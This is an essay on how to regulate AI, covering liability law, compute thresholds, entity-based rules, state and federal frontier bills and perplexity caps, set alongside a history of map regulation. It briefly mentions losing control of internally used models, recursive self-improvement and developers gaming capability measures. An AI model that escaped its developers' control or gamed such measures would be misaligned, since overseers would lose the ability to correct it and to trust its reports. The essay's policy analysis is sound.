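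One argument for relying on existing legal categories divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on Jotwell illustrates this with legal software: creating a better language model is invention, using it to build a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to retrain people, change how they work and satisfy regulators. If most of a technology's effects come through diffusion, they will appear in particular applications, in hospitals, banks and law firms that already have rules and supervisors. The slow pace should give those supervisors time to see problems and respond.

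Prospect magazine summarises the essay as saying that neither electricity nor the internet needed a thoroughgoing overhaul of the law. The word "thoroughgoing" matters because electricity still needed some rules of its own, such as those on insulation. Its history therefore supports leaving contract and negligence law mostly alone while adding some rules specific to the technology.

Slow diffusion also does not protect against people who want to do harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) pressed Kapoor and Narayanan on whether AI is normal. He accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers were different, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. Replying that May in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt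 anything. They propose to counter misuse through resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single point of control. For cyberattacks, this could mean repairing vulnerable software before attackers get to it.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. They think such measures sometimes make sense but need a stronger justification. Their own alternative is resilience, and they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. If that continues, they expect governments to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Their case for existing institutions therefore depends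 on those institutions doing much more than they do now.

Kapoor and Narayanan have kept the theory through a year of rapid progress in AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own development. When Google reported in May that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors objected that the supposedly single prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

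By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still think the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than its abilities do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

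The exception for a discontinuity is reasonable, but recursive self-improvement, if it happened, might leave too little time for ordinary lawmaking. Legislators would therefore have to prepare for it while the framework still seemed to be working.

Kapoor and colleagues also write that institutions need "serious reforms", and they criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. Their examples include bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In such cases an old rule applies without difficulty but may do harm by keeping out something useful.

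### Whether old law applies, suffices or beats a new statute

Defenders of existing law often move between saying that old law applies to a new technology, that it is enough, and that new law would do worse. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person could accept one and reject the others.

Some existing law nearly always applies, so finding one that does goes only a little way towards showing that existing law is enough. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits somebody, and no engineer can say whether the cause was the code, the training data or an interaction between several systems. Dickinson admits that fault-based rules are hard to apply here, and he lists ways courts could respond. They could leave the loss with the victim, make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, or presume that the manufacturer was careless unless it proves otherwise.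 They could also adopt a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis and ask whether the system causes less harm than the average for humans and machines doing the same task.

Dickinson says that many of the existing legal categories could work. But the victim gets nothing under some and full compensation under others. Until a court chooses one, the manufacturer doesn't know what the law requires, even though everyone agrees that tort law applies. The court also makes policy when it chooses, based on the evidence that two parties happened to bring.

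It is harder to say whether existing law is enough, partly because courts have to wait for a lawsuit. Someone has to be injured, find a lawyer and refuse to settle, and then it may take years for an appeal court to issue a ruling that binds anyone else. Dickinson sees an advantage in this, since judges then know what happened. He is right when the harm is modest and money can repair it. But a company may sell a product to millions of people before the first judgment, and by then the product would be expensive to change.

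A product can cause harm that no individual plaintiff can prove. Suppose doctors fail to spot a disease in 400 of every 10,000 patients who have it, and a diagnostic program that replaces them misses those 400 and another 100. The program has harmed 100 people, and a regulator could see this by comparing the totals. But if nobody can tell which of the 500 a doctor would have caught, each patient can show only a one in five chance that the program made the difference. Courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 500 would normally lose, though some courts make exceptions for lost chances in medical cases.

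Dickinson argues that the law owes no compensation to someone who cannot show a wrong, and that private insurance can cover the loss more efficiently. Insurance would help the patients, but it would give the program's maker little reason to fix the program, because the patients' insurers would be paying. Harms can also go uncompensated when each person loses only a little. If a misleading website costs a million people $5 each, hardly anyone will sue, even though the losses total $5 million. Class actions can combine such claims, but only if the victims find out and their cases are similar enough.

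The claim that new law would do worse than existing law requires comparing real legislatures with real courts. Dickinson accuses advocates of regulation of the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's name for comparing a flawed arrangement with an ideal one. Litigation should also be judged as it works in practice. A large company can settle the cases it expects to lose and appeal the ones it expects to win, so wealth can influence precedents as well as statutes. Defenders of existing law can cite favourable examples such as biotechnology, but these do not show that every new statute is a mistake.

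Dickinson says no new law is needed against "dark patterns", website designs that trick people into buying or agreeing to things, because the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 and state consumer laws already prohibit deceptive practices. But those laws are themselves statutes, and they removed the need to prove that a seller meant to deceive, which the common law of fraud requires. The federal act also gives an agency plenty of the discretion he distrusts. His example supports broad statutes over narrow ones much better than it supports courts over legislatures.

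He prefers to wait until a technology demonstrably causes harm, which also assumes that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. A company worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay for at most a fiftieth of it. The threat of a lawsuit gives that company little more reason to prevent a $50 billion accident than a $1 billion one.

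## The case for regulating developers and inputs instead of outputs

If a company can cause far more damage than it could ever pay for, a government may want to act before anything goes wrong. It can inspect each product and use, as safety agencies do with drugs and toys, or it can inspect the companies that develop the technology and the computing power, data and money they put into it. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues for the second approach in *AI Is Not A Product*. He accepts that today's AI systems are products and that AI is in many ways a normal technology, but he objects that product regulators compare the harms of a new thing with the harms of the old one. This works for e-cigarettes, which regulators can compare with cigarettes, but he thinks it works badly for a technology that people want precisely because it will change so much.

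### Leicht's case against product rules

Leicht first argues that the general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to a criminal, and that a developer can't easily remove one use and keep the other. Officials who deal with fraud will see only the scams and unions will see only the lost jobs, so both will ask for restrictions, while hardly anyone will lobby for the pupils who benefit from the tutoring. Courts can't weigh the total harms against the benefits either, because a company doesn't escape one injured person's claim by showing that it helped a million others.

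Leicht is right that product rules rarely weigh a harm in one field against a benefit in another, but the criticism is somewhat unfair to product regulators, who do weigh harms against benefits within a field. They approve chemotherapy drugs, which are poisonous, because cancer is worse, and American courts often make a similar comparison in cases about defective design. A drug's benefits and side effects mostly fall on the same patients, and one agency considers both. An agency that polices fraud, however, has no authority to weigh fraud against better exam results.

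Leicht also argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, don't fit the usual way of assigning responsibility. Normally, users are responsible for misusing a tool, and its maker is responsible if it fails in its advertised use. But an agent might serve many people at once, follow vague instructions, or do something nobody wanted. He thinks strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, could stop companies from deploying agents because they can't predict what an agent will do.

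The law has dealt with unpredictable agents before, though. Employers pay for their employees' negligence at work without being able to predict each mistake, and insurers can set premiums based on the average loss. A legislature can also decide who is responsible. California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

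Leicht's example of a cumulative harm is the effect of smartphones and social media on teenagers' mental health. If these products did cause a decline in mental health, as some researchers believe, no single phone or app was responsible, so a regulator who reviewed each one before its release would probably have approved them all. But a regulator who watched Apple's research budget would have missed the problem too. The example is a good argument for studying the combined effect of many products, but a weaker one for regulating inputs.

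Leicht's point about internal use is harder to answer. Product rules generally apply when a company sells something or offers it to the public. A developer that uses its most capable model only internally, perhaps to help build the next one, has done neither. Leicht considers losing control of such a model one of the most severe risks in AI, and a rule that depends on sale or release would not apply until later, if ever.

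### How a compute threshold works and how it ages

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model, is the input that regulators can measure most easily. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. For language models, training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ operations. One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take almost 8,000 years, so a developer might run 30,000 such chips for about three months.

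*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that compute is a useful measure because it is fairly easy to define and verify and, for a given type of model, correlates strongly with ability. It adds that a high threshold exempts small developers, who can't afford that much training. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could also predict roughly how capable the next model would be, as long as developers made progress mainly by enlarging pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

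California's legislature passed a bill with such a threshold in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

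Legislators added the cost condition by amendment after critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so companies far from the frontier would eventually reach 10²⁶ operations. But because a model had to meet both conditions, falling prices could also exempt models above the compute threshold. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training with 10²⁶ operations could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, or roughly 28% a year. At the 2029 price, a developer could use three times the bill's compute threshold for $93 million and remain exempt. Prices may have fallen even faster. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

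Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. Legislators who want to monitor whoever is at the frontier should let it rise as the frontier does. But a rising threshold makes no sense for controlling dangerous abilities, because a model that can help somebody build a weapon is no safer when it is cheap, and is probably more dangerous because more people can afford it. An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold, but that clause was removed over the summer under political pressure.

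A threshold also becomes outdated when progress stops depending on training compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in the month of Newsom's veto. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The model did better when it had longer to think, but this extra computing did not count as training because it happened when people used the model. A few months later a smaller model, o3-mini, matched o1 in mathematics and coding, though OpenAI probably used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train it.

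Training compute is also becoming harder to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute used to generate training data with another model. Developers could also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to build a powerful model that falls below the threshold. The regulator would have to decide whether the new model should be covered too. These questions can be answered, but different states could answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to structure their training to stay just under the threshold.

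Officials can update a threshold, as the European Commission is allowed to do with the one in the EU AI Act, or replace it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This sounds more sensible, since capabilities are what people worry about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer that is regulated only if it finds a dangerous capability has a good reason not to look for one.

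### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most of this by regulating large developers as organisations, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI, though they stress that the figure is only an illustration. They argue that the list of companies spending that much changes more slowly than the models do, and that legislators who know little about AI can follow it more easily.

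Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer keeps changing its models after release, and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Some risks don't come from any one model, such as a foreign government stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the company's security.

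Regulating developers also makes some rules easier to draft. If a law requires a safety report for every new model, somebody has to decide whether a slightly retrained model is new. A law for developers could instead require a report at regular intervals, and another whenever the company makes a decision likely to produce a large gain in ability, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

Their sample wording still leaves a problem of definition. It covers research meant to produce models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company's lawyers could argue at length about which projects qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a different kind of evasion, in which a company splits its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with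 so few firms at the frontier. They are probably right, but a dispute over what counts as covered research could arise even with a single company.

They don't want entity-based regulation to be the only kind, and their proposal excludes systems built for one task, such as processing insurance claims. But they warn that rules for particular uses can be more burdensome than rules for developers. Under a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, for instance, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

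### The state laws

Three states have enacted laws close to this approach. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the state attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework.

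New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

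SB 53 is the kind of hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step. Compute determines which developers it covers, but many of its duties concern how the company behaves. It avoids one weakness of SB 1047 by counting revenue, so a company doesn't escape the heavier duties when training gets cheaper. But a rich company can avoid the law by keeping its models below 10²⁶ operations, and a new company with a very capable model and few customers has only the lighter duties.

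A bigger weakness is that developers write their own frameworks, so a law that holds them to those frameworks can also give them a reason to promise less. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal law, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

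### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override state laws on AI developers, including all three frontier laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Congress had three newer proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. None of the three has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

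Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would set no binding federal safety standards and would leave evaluations to independent verification organisations. In the July version, which Obernolte introduced, the government would license these organisations, and developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they deployed it. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists that version's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally.

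Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent organisations but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration regularly stops the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A licensing law would at least give developers written criteria before they applied. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

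The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally, which addresses Leicht's worry about models that never reach the market. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could make companies limit the inputs to development or how fast their models' capabilities grow, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

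The draft would go beyond regulating inputs by also making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is close to the liability Leicht objects to. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the draft as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

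### Perplexity as a limit

A regulator that wants to limit how fast capabilities grow needs a way to measure them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

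Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability assigned to the actual next token. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these recorded probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 at one step and 1/8 at the next. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a rule limiting ability would set a minimum perplexity.

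A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold. It would still apply if a developer found a more efficient way to pretrain models and reached lower perplexity with the same compute.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This objection seems especially serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity limit could therefore miss much the same kind of progress that compute thresholds missed in o1. The companies would also need to agree on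 a test, since perplexity depends on the text used and how each model divides it into tokens.

### Harms that input rules miss

Compute, spending and perplexity are all proxies for harm. Somebody still has to decide how much of each is acceptable, and that person will know less about the likely benefits and harms than a medical regulator knows about those of a diagnostic program. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that government intervention becomes blunter the further upstream it happens. They see advantages in regulating cloud companies, which already meter their customers' computing and could cut off a dangerous project at once. But a cloud company that cuts off a model prevents people from using it for tutoring as well as for crime. Regulating upstream therefore doesn't remove the trade-offs that Leicht complains about, though it may leave them to one authority instead of twenty.

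Small models are a more specific problem. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to deal with one kind by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That could work for a danger officials have already thought of, but a government that writes a special threshold for each dangerous subject has to predict the dangers one by one, which is what critics say makes use-based rules inadequate. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that entity-based regulation might not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest, among other measures, investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

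The upstream approach is weakest against ordinary harms. A small firm selling a hiring program that wrongly rejects older applicants will never come near 10²⁶ operations or $1 billion of research, so a frontier law will do nothing for those applicants. Leicht accepts that his approach means tolerating "some preventable near-future harms", including scams and lost jobs, and says he has seen no way to prevent them without preventing the whole disruption. This seems much too pessimistic. An employer can test a hiring program for bias before using it without stopping anyone else from using AI. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that officials who regulate applications know the setting, so they can set a maximum error rate for medical diagnosis and check whether the limit is reducing harm. Often the agency and its legal powers already exist.

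Leicht's remaining argument is that political capital is scarce, so working on product rules leaves less time for better ones. The states only weakly support this. Their legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and California passed SB 53 as well as other AI laws. His argument fits Congress better, where only one of the three frontier proposals has a Republican sponsor.

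### Where the three views part

The disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept and partly about questions that past cases can help answer. One is whether officials could have foreseen the gaps when they put a new technology under an old rule. Kim's charge of a fallacy makes sense only if they could have, because an official who missed something nobody could have known did not reason badly. Easterbrook and Dickinson think such forecasting is mostly hopeless.

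The argument for keeping existing categories holds only if, in most cases, the law then repaired the gaps with tolerable losses. Those losses include the harm people suffered while they waited and any useful inventions that the old rule kept off the market.

Leicht, like Ball and Ramakrishnan, thinks that rules written for each use of a general technology cannot address its worst harms. If such rules turn out to address most harms, the only remaining reason to regulate developers would be the dangers that arise during training or inside the company.

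## Online maps governed as printed maps and land surveys

Governments regulated printed maps and land surveys long before maps went online, so officials already had plenty of rules to apply to online maps. Those rules mostly concern who may draw a map, how accurate it has to be and what it may show. Alexander and Jankowska (2018) observe in *Rights in Geospatial Information* that geographic data used to have value mostly once somebody had drawn it on a map. They think the greatest value may now lie in the data itself. Some of that data is about the people using the map, since a phone running a map application can record where its owner goes, which a printed map can't do.

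### Surveyors' licences

All 50 American states license land surveyors, who help establish property boundaries. By the early 2000s, many people who were not surveyors were making maps with geographic information systems (GIS), software that stores and displays data by location. Joffe (2002), in *Surveyors and GIS Professionals Reach Accord*, warned that many state laws, read literally, would require a surveyor to supervise road maps, tax maps and maps of river basins. After 13 months of work, a task force from seven professional associations recommended requiring a licence only for people who take original measurements and turn them into "authoritative" maps. It also wanted the laws to define surveying without naming particular technologies.

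The national council of state licensing boards adopted much of this in 2006. Its model rules, which NSGIC's *GIS & Land Surveyors Requirements for Licensing* reproduces, require a surveyor for authoritative boundary maps but not for general guides for motorists and pedestrians. But the rules apply only in states that adopt them, and boards in three states later took action against small mapping businesses.

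The first was Vizaline, a Mississippi company with six employees. It took the written boundary descriptions in property deeds, drew them as lines on satellite images and sold the images to community banks. The banks wanted to check small properties that secured their loans, and full surveys of those properties would have cost too much. Vizaline told its customers that the drawings were not legal surveys, and it recommended hiring a surveyor if the lines in a deed did not form a closed shape. In 2017 the state board sued Vizaline for unlicensed surveying and demanded everything it had earned.

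Vizaline argued that the First Amendment protects its maps as speech. In *Vizaline, L.L.C. v. Sarah Tracy* (2020), the Fifth Circuit gave the company a narrow victory. It held that licensing laws are not exempt from the First Amendment, but left a lower court to decide whether the maps counted as speech. The board settled that December and agreed that using deeds to draw boundary lines on satellite images is not surveying, according to the Institute for Justice's *Innovative Mississippi Analytics Firm Free to Expand Its Business* (2020). The institute is a law firm that opposes many licensing rules and represented the mapmakers in all three states.

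Michael Jones, a drone photographer in North Carolina, was less successful. He advertised orthomosaic maps, which combine many overlapping aerial photographs into one image that a customer can measure. A construction company, for example, could use one to estimate how much gravel was on a site. The state board told Jones in 2019 that he was surveying without a licence, so he stopped developing the mapping business, and in 2021 he sued. The Fourth Circuit ruled for the board in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter* (2024). The judges thought the law regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally, so the state had to show only a reasonable fit between the law and a substantial public interest.

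Jones may still sell aerial photographs, and the board has said it will not act against maps that contain no measurable information. To sell maps that do contain it, he would need a licence, which can require nine years of experience under a surveyor and at least two exams for somebody with only a high-school education. That seems excessive for estimating amounts of gravel. The breadth of the definition also worried other mapmakers in the state. The state's mapping council, the GICC (2019), discussed a list of cases with the surveying board, including the tracking of bald eagles by satellite.

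In California, Ryan Crownholm's website, MySitePlan.com, draws site plans from public GIS data and satellite images. Homeowners use them to show a building department where they want to put a shed or remove a tree. The state board fined the business $1,000 in December 2021 and ordered it to stop. According to the Institute for Justice, the site had produced more than 42,000 plans in its first decade, and local building officials had taught Crownholm how to draw them. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the board in *Ryan Crownholm v. Richard Moore* (2024). The judges said that local departments could not legally allow unlicensed surveying, and that somebody might use a plan years later to settle a dispute with a neighbour. The board had cited the business a second time in October 2023, and Crownholm appealed that citation.

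On 20 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either Jones's or Crownholm's case, so both rulings stand, although the California one is unpublished and does not bind later courts. Suderman (2026), writing for the mapmakers' lawyers, notes that eight of the nine justices had recently found in *Chiles v. Salazar* that lower courts scrutinised a restriction on occupational speech too weakly. *Chiles* concerned conversion therapy, and the Ninth Circuit had relied on its own conversion therapy decisions when it ruled against Crownholm, so the reasoning in that ruling may not survive another challenge.

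The boards have a reasonable argument about boundaries. The Fourth Circuit cited a Massachusetts case in which a court ordered part of a condominium building removed because it crossed a boundary by 13.2 inches. When lawyers asked Jones's own expert what would protect customers from incompetent mapmakers without the law, he agreed that his answer amounted to "buyer beware". *The Board Regulates Conduct, Not Tools*, a post on a California surveyors' forum, argues that a new tool does not change what the person using it is doing.

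That reply is good against someone who uses a drone to mark out a boundary but weak against Crownholm, because a building department that wants a proper survey can ask for one. Mississippi's board eventually accepted that drawing known boundaries on a satellite image is not surveying, and the state's residents can still hire a licensed surveyor when they need one.

### Map secrecy in China and India

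China's rules were meant to protect state secrets and territorial claims. In May 2010 the State Bureau of Surveying and Mapping issued a standard that required online map services to have a licence. The conditions included keeping the map server in China, getting provincial approval for the data and having no record of leaks in the past three years, according to Internet Governance Project's *China's control over Internet map service* (2010). Electronics360's *Google as Internet Map Service Provider Left Out in the Cold* (2010) reports that by August the bureau had widened its definition of these services to include maps on mobile phones.

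*China issues mapping licences, launches Google Earth challenger* (Johns-Putra, 2011) summarises two reasons that Song Chaozhi, the bureau's deputy director, gave for tighter control. He said that some mapmakers had a "weak sense of national territory" and left out land that China claims, and that people might upload the locations of sensitive sites. These concerns apply to online maps at least as much as to printed ones. The officials also noticed that readers could now add to a map, which was new. State television criticised an internet forum whose users had marked military sites, though the forum's owner said it had only 28 visits a day and that Google Earth was the real target.

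AFP's *China grants web mapping licences to 31 firms* (September 2010) reported that Nokia was the only foreign company to have applied for a licence. By early 2011 the bureau had issued 38 licences. It launched the final version of MapWorld, its own free online map, the day before it announced the latest of them. Like the Post Office in 1880, the bureau was competing with companies that needed its permission to operate.

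India's rules were written for maps with a publisher, who could submit them for clearance before printing. In early 2013 Google held a contest, the Mapathon, in which Indians added hospitals, restaurants and other places near them to Google Maps. The Survey of India, the national mapping agency, complained to the police that Google had not asked for permission, and federal investigators opened a preliminary inquiry the next year. It is hard to see how Google could have followed the old procedure, because the contest had many contributors and an online map has no final version to submit.

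In 2016 the Indian government proposed a law that would have gone further, requiring a licence for almost anyone who collected or published geographic data, with fines of up to a billion rupees. It dropped the proposal after widespread criticism. In February 2021 it let Indian companies collect and publish most map data without prior approval, partly because much of the same data was already available abroad. Foreign companies still cannot collect the most precise data themselves, so when Google's Street View returned to India in 2022, Indian partners took the photographs.

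Keeping military sites secret is a legitimate aim, but a domestic licence does little to achieve it when foreign satellites can photograph the same sites. The rules also made it harder for Indian companies to use information that their foreign competitors could download.

### Who pays when a map is wrong

American courts had to decide whether a map is more like a machine or a book. The seller of a defective product can be strictly liable for an injury. Publishers have much more protection, because courts worry that authors will stop writing if any factual error could lead to a lawsuit.

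In 1964 an airliner crashed while approaching Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. Jeppesen's chart for the approach showed the route from above and from the side. The two drawings seemed to have the same scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other only three. The numbers printed on the chart were correct, but in *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the chart was a defective product, because pilots rely on the drawings to understand the numbers at a glance.

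Ten years later, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court heard the case of two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. It refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a book. The judges compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

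Navigation software resembles a compass in that it calculates a position and a route, and a book in that it publishes descriptions of places to the public. In 2009 Lauren Rosenberg was following Google's walking directions along a Utah road with no sidewalk when a car hit her. A state trial court dismissed her claim against Google in 2011, reasoning that Google was a publisher and owed her no duty.

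The comparison with a publisher leaves out the company's ability to learn about an error and correct it for everyone. Philip Paxson drowned in 2022 after driving off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina. His family sued the next year, alleging that Google Maps had directed him there even though local people had reported the collapse to the company. Google could have removed the bridge from every user's map, whereas a book's publisher cannot change copies it has already sold. Under ordinary negligence law, a court can take this into account by considering what the company knew and how long it had to act.

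### Street View and Wi-Fi

These rules barely addressed what a mapmaker learns about other people. When Google launched Street View in 2007, the public complained mostly about the photographs. A Pennsylvania couple sued over pictures of their house taken from their private driveway and eventually received one dollar for trespass.

Google's cars were also recording the names and locations of Wi-Fi networks. This improved the map service, because a phone can estimate its position by comparing the networks it detects with a list of known ones. In 2010 the data protection authority in Hamburg asked to examine what the cars were collecting. Google then admitted, on 14 May, that the cars had also been storing the contents of messages sent over unencrypted networks, which turned out to include emails and passwords. China issued its mapping standard three days later. Chinese officials were worried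 about what Google's maps showed, while the German officials were worried about what its cars recorded.

Google said at first that it had collected the messages by mistake. In 2012 the US Federal Communications Commission reported that an engineer had written the code to collect them and had told colleagues about it. The commission proposed a $25,000 fine for obstructing its investigation but none for the collection itself, because it found no clear precedent on unencrypted Wi-Fi. In 2013 Google paid $7 million to settle with 38 states.

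In a separate class action, Google argued that Wi-Fi signals were "radio communications", which the wiretap law generally lets anyone receive if the public can easily pick them up. Wi-Fi does travel by radio, but in 2013 the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had meant something more like a broadcast, which people intend others to hear. Courts therefore used a 1986 statute to fill this gap, but did so about six years after the collection began. The cars had stopped collecting the data by then, so the ruling served mainly to warn others.

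### Location histories and the police

In 2009 Google introduced Location History, an optional service that recorded where a user's phone had been. Police soon wanted these records, and older cases suggested that they might not need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court had held that people lose their expectation of privacy in bank records and dialled telephone numbers because they have handed this information to a company, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The doctrine covers a location history if it is just another business record.

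The court first rejected that comparison for mobile phone companies in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). To connect Timothy Carpenter to a series of robberies, the FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers his phone had used. The records contained almost 13,000 location points, and investigators got them with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The justices held, five to four, that this was a search and that police generally need a warrant for it. They reasoned in part that phone records had made it cheap to follow anybody, including people not under suspicion at the time.

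*Carpenter* concerned a long record of one suspect's movements. It left open what police may do when they know the time and place of a crime but have no suspect. In such cases, they began using geofence warrants to ask Google for a list of every phone in the area. Google received 982 of these warrants from American police in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. To answer one, it had to search the histories of everybody who used the service, across hundreds of millions of accounts.

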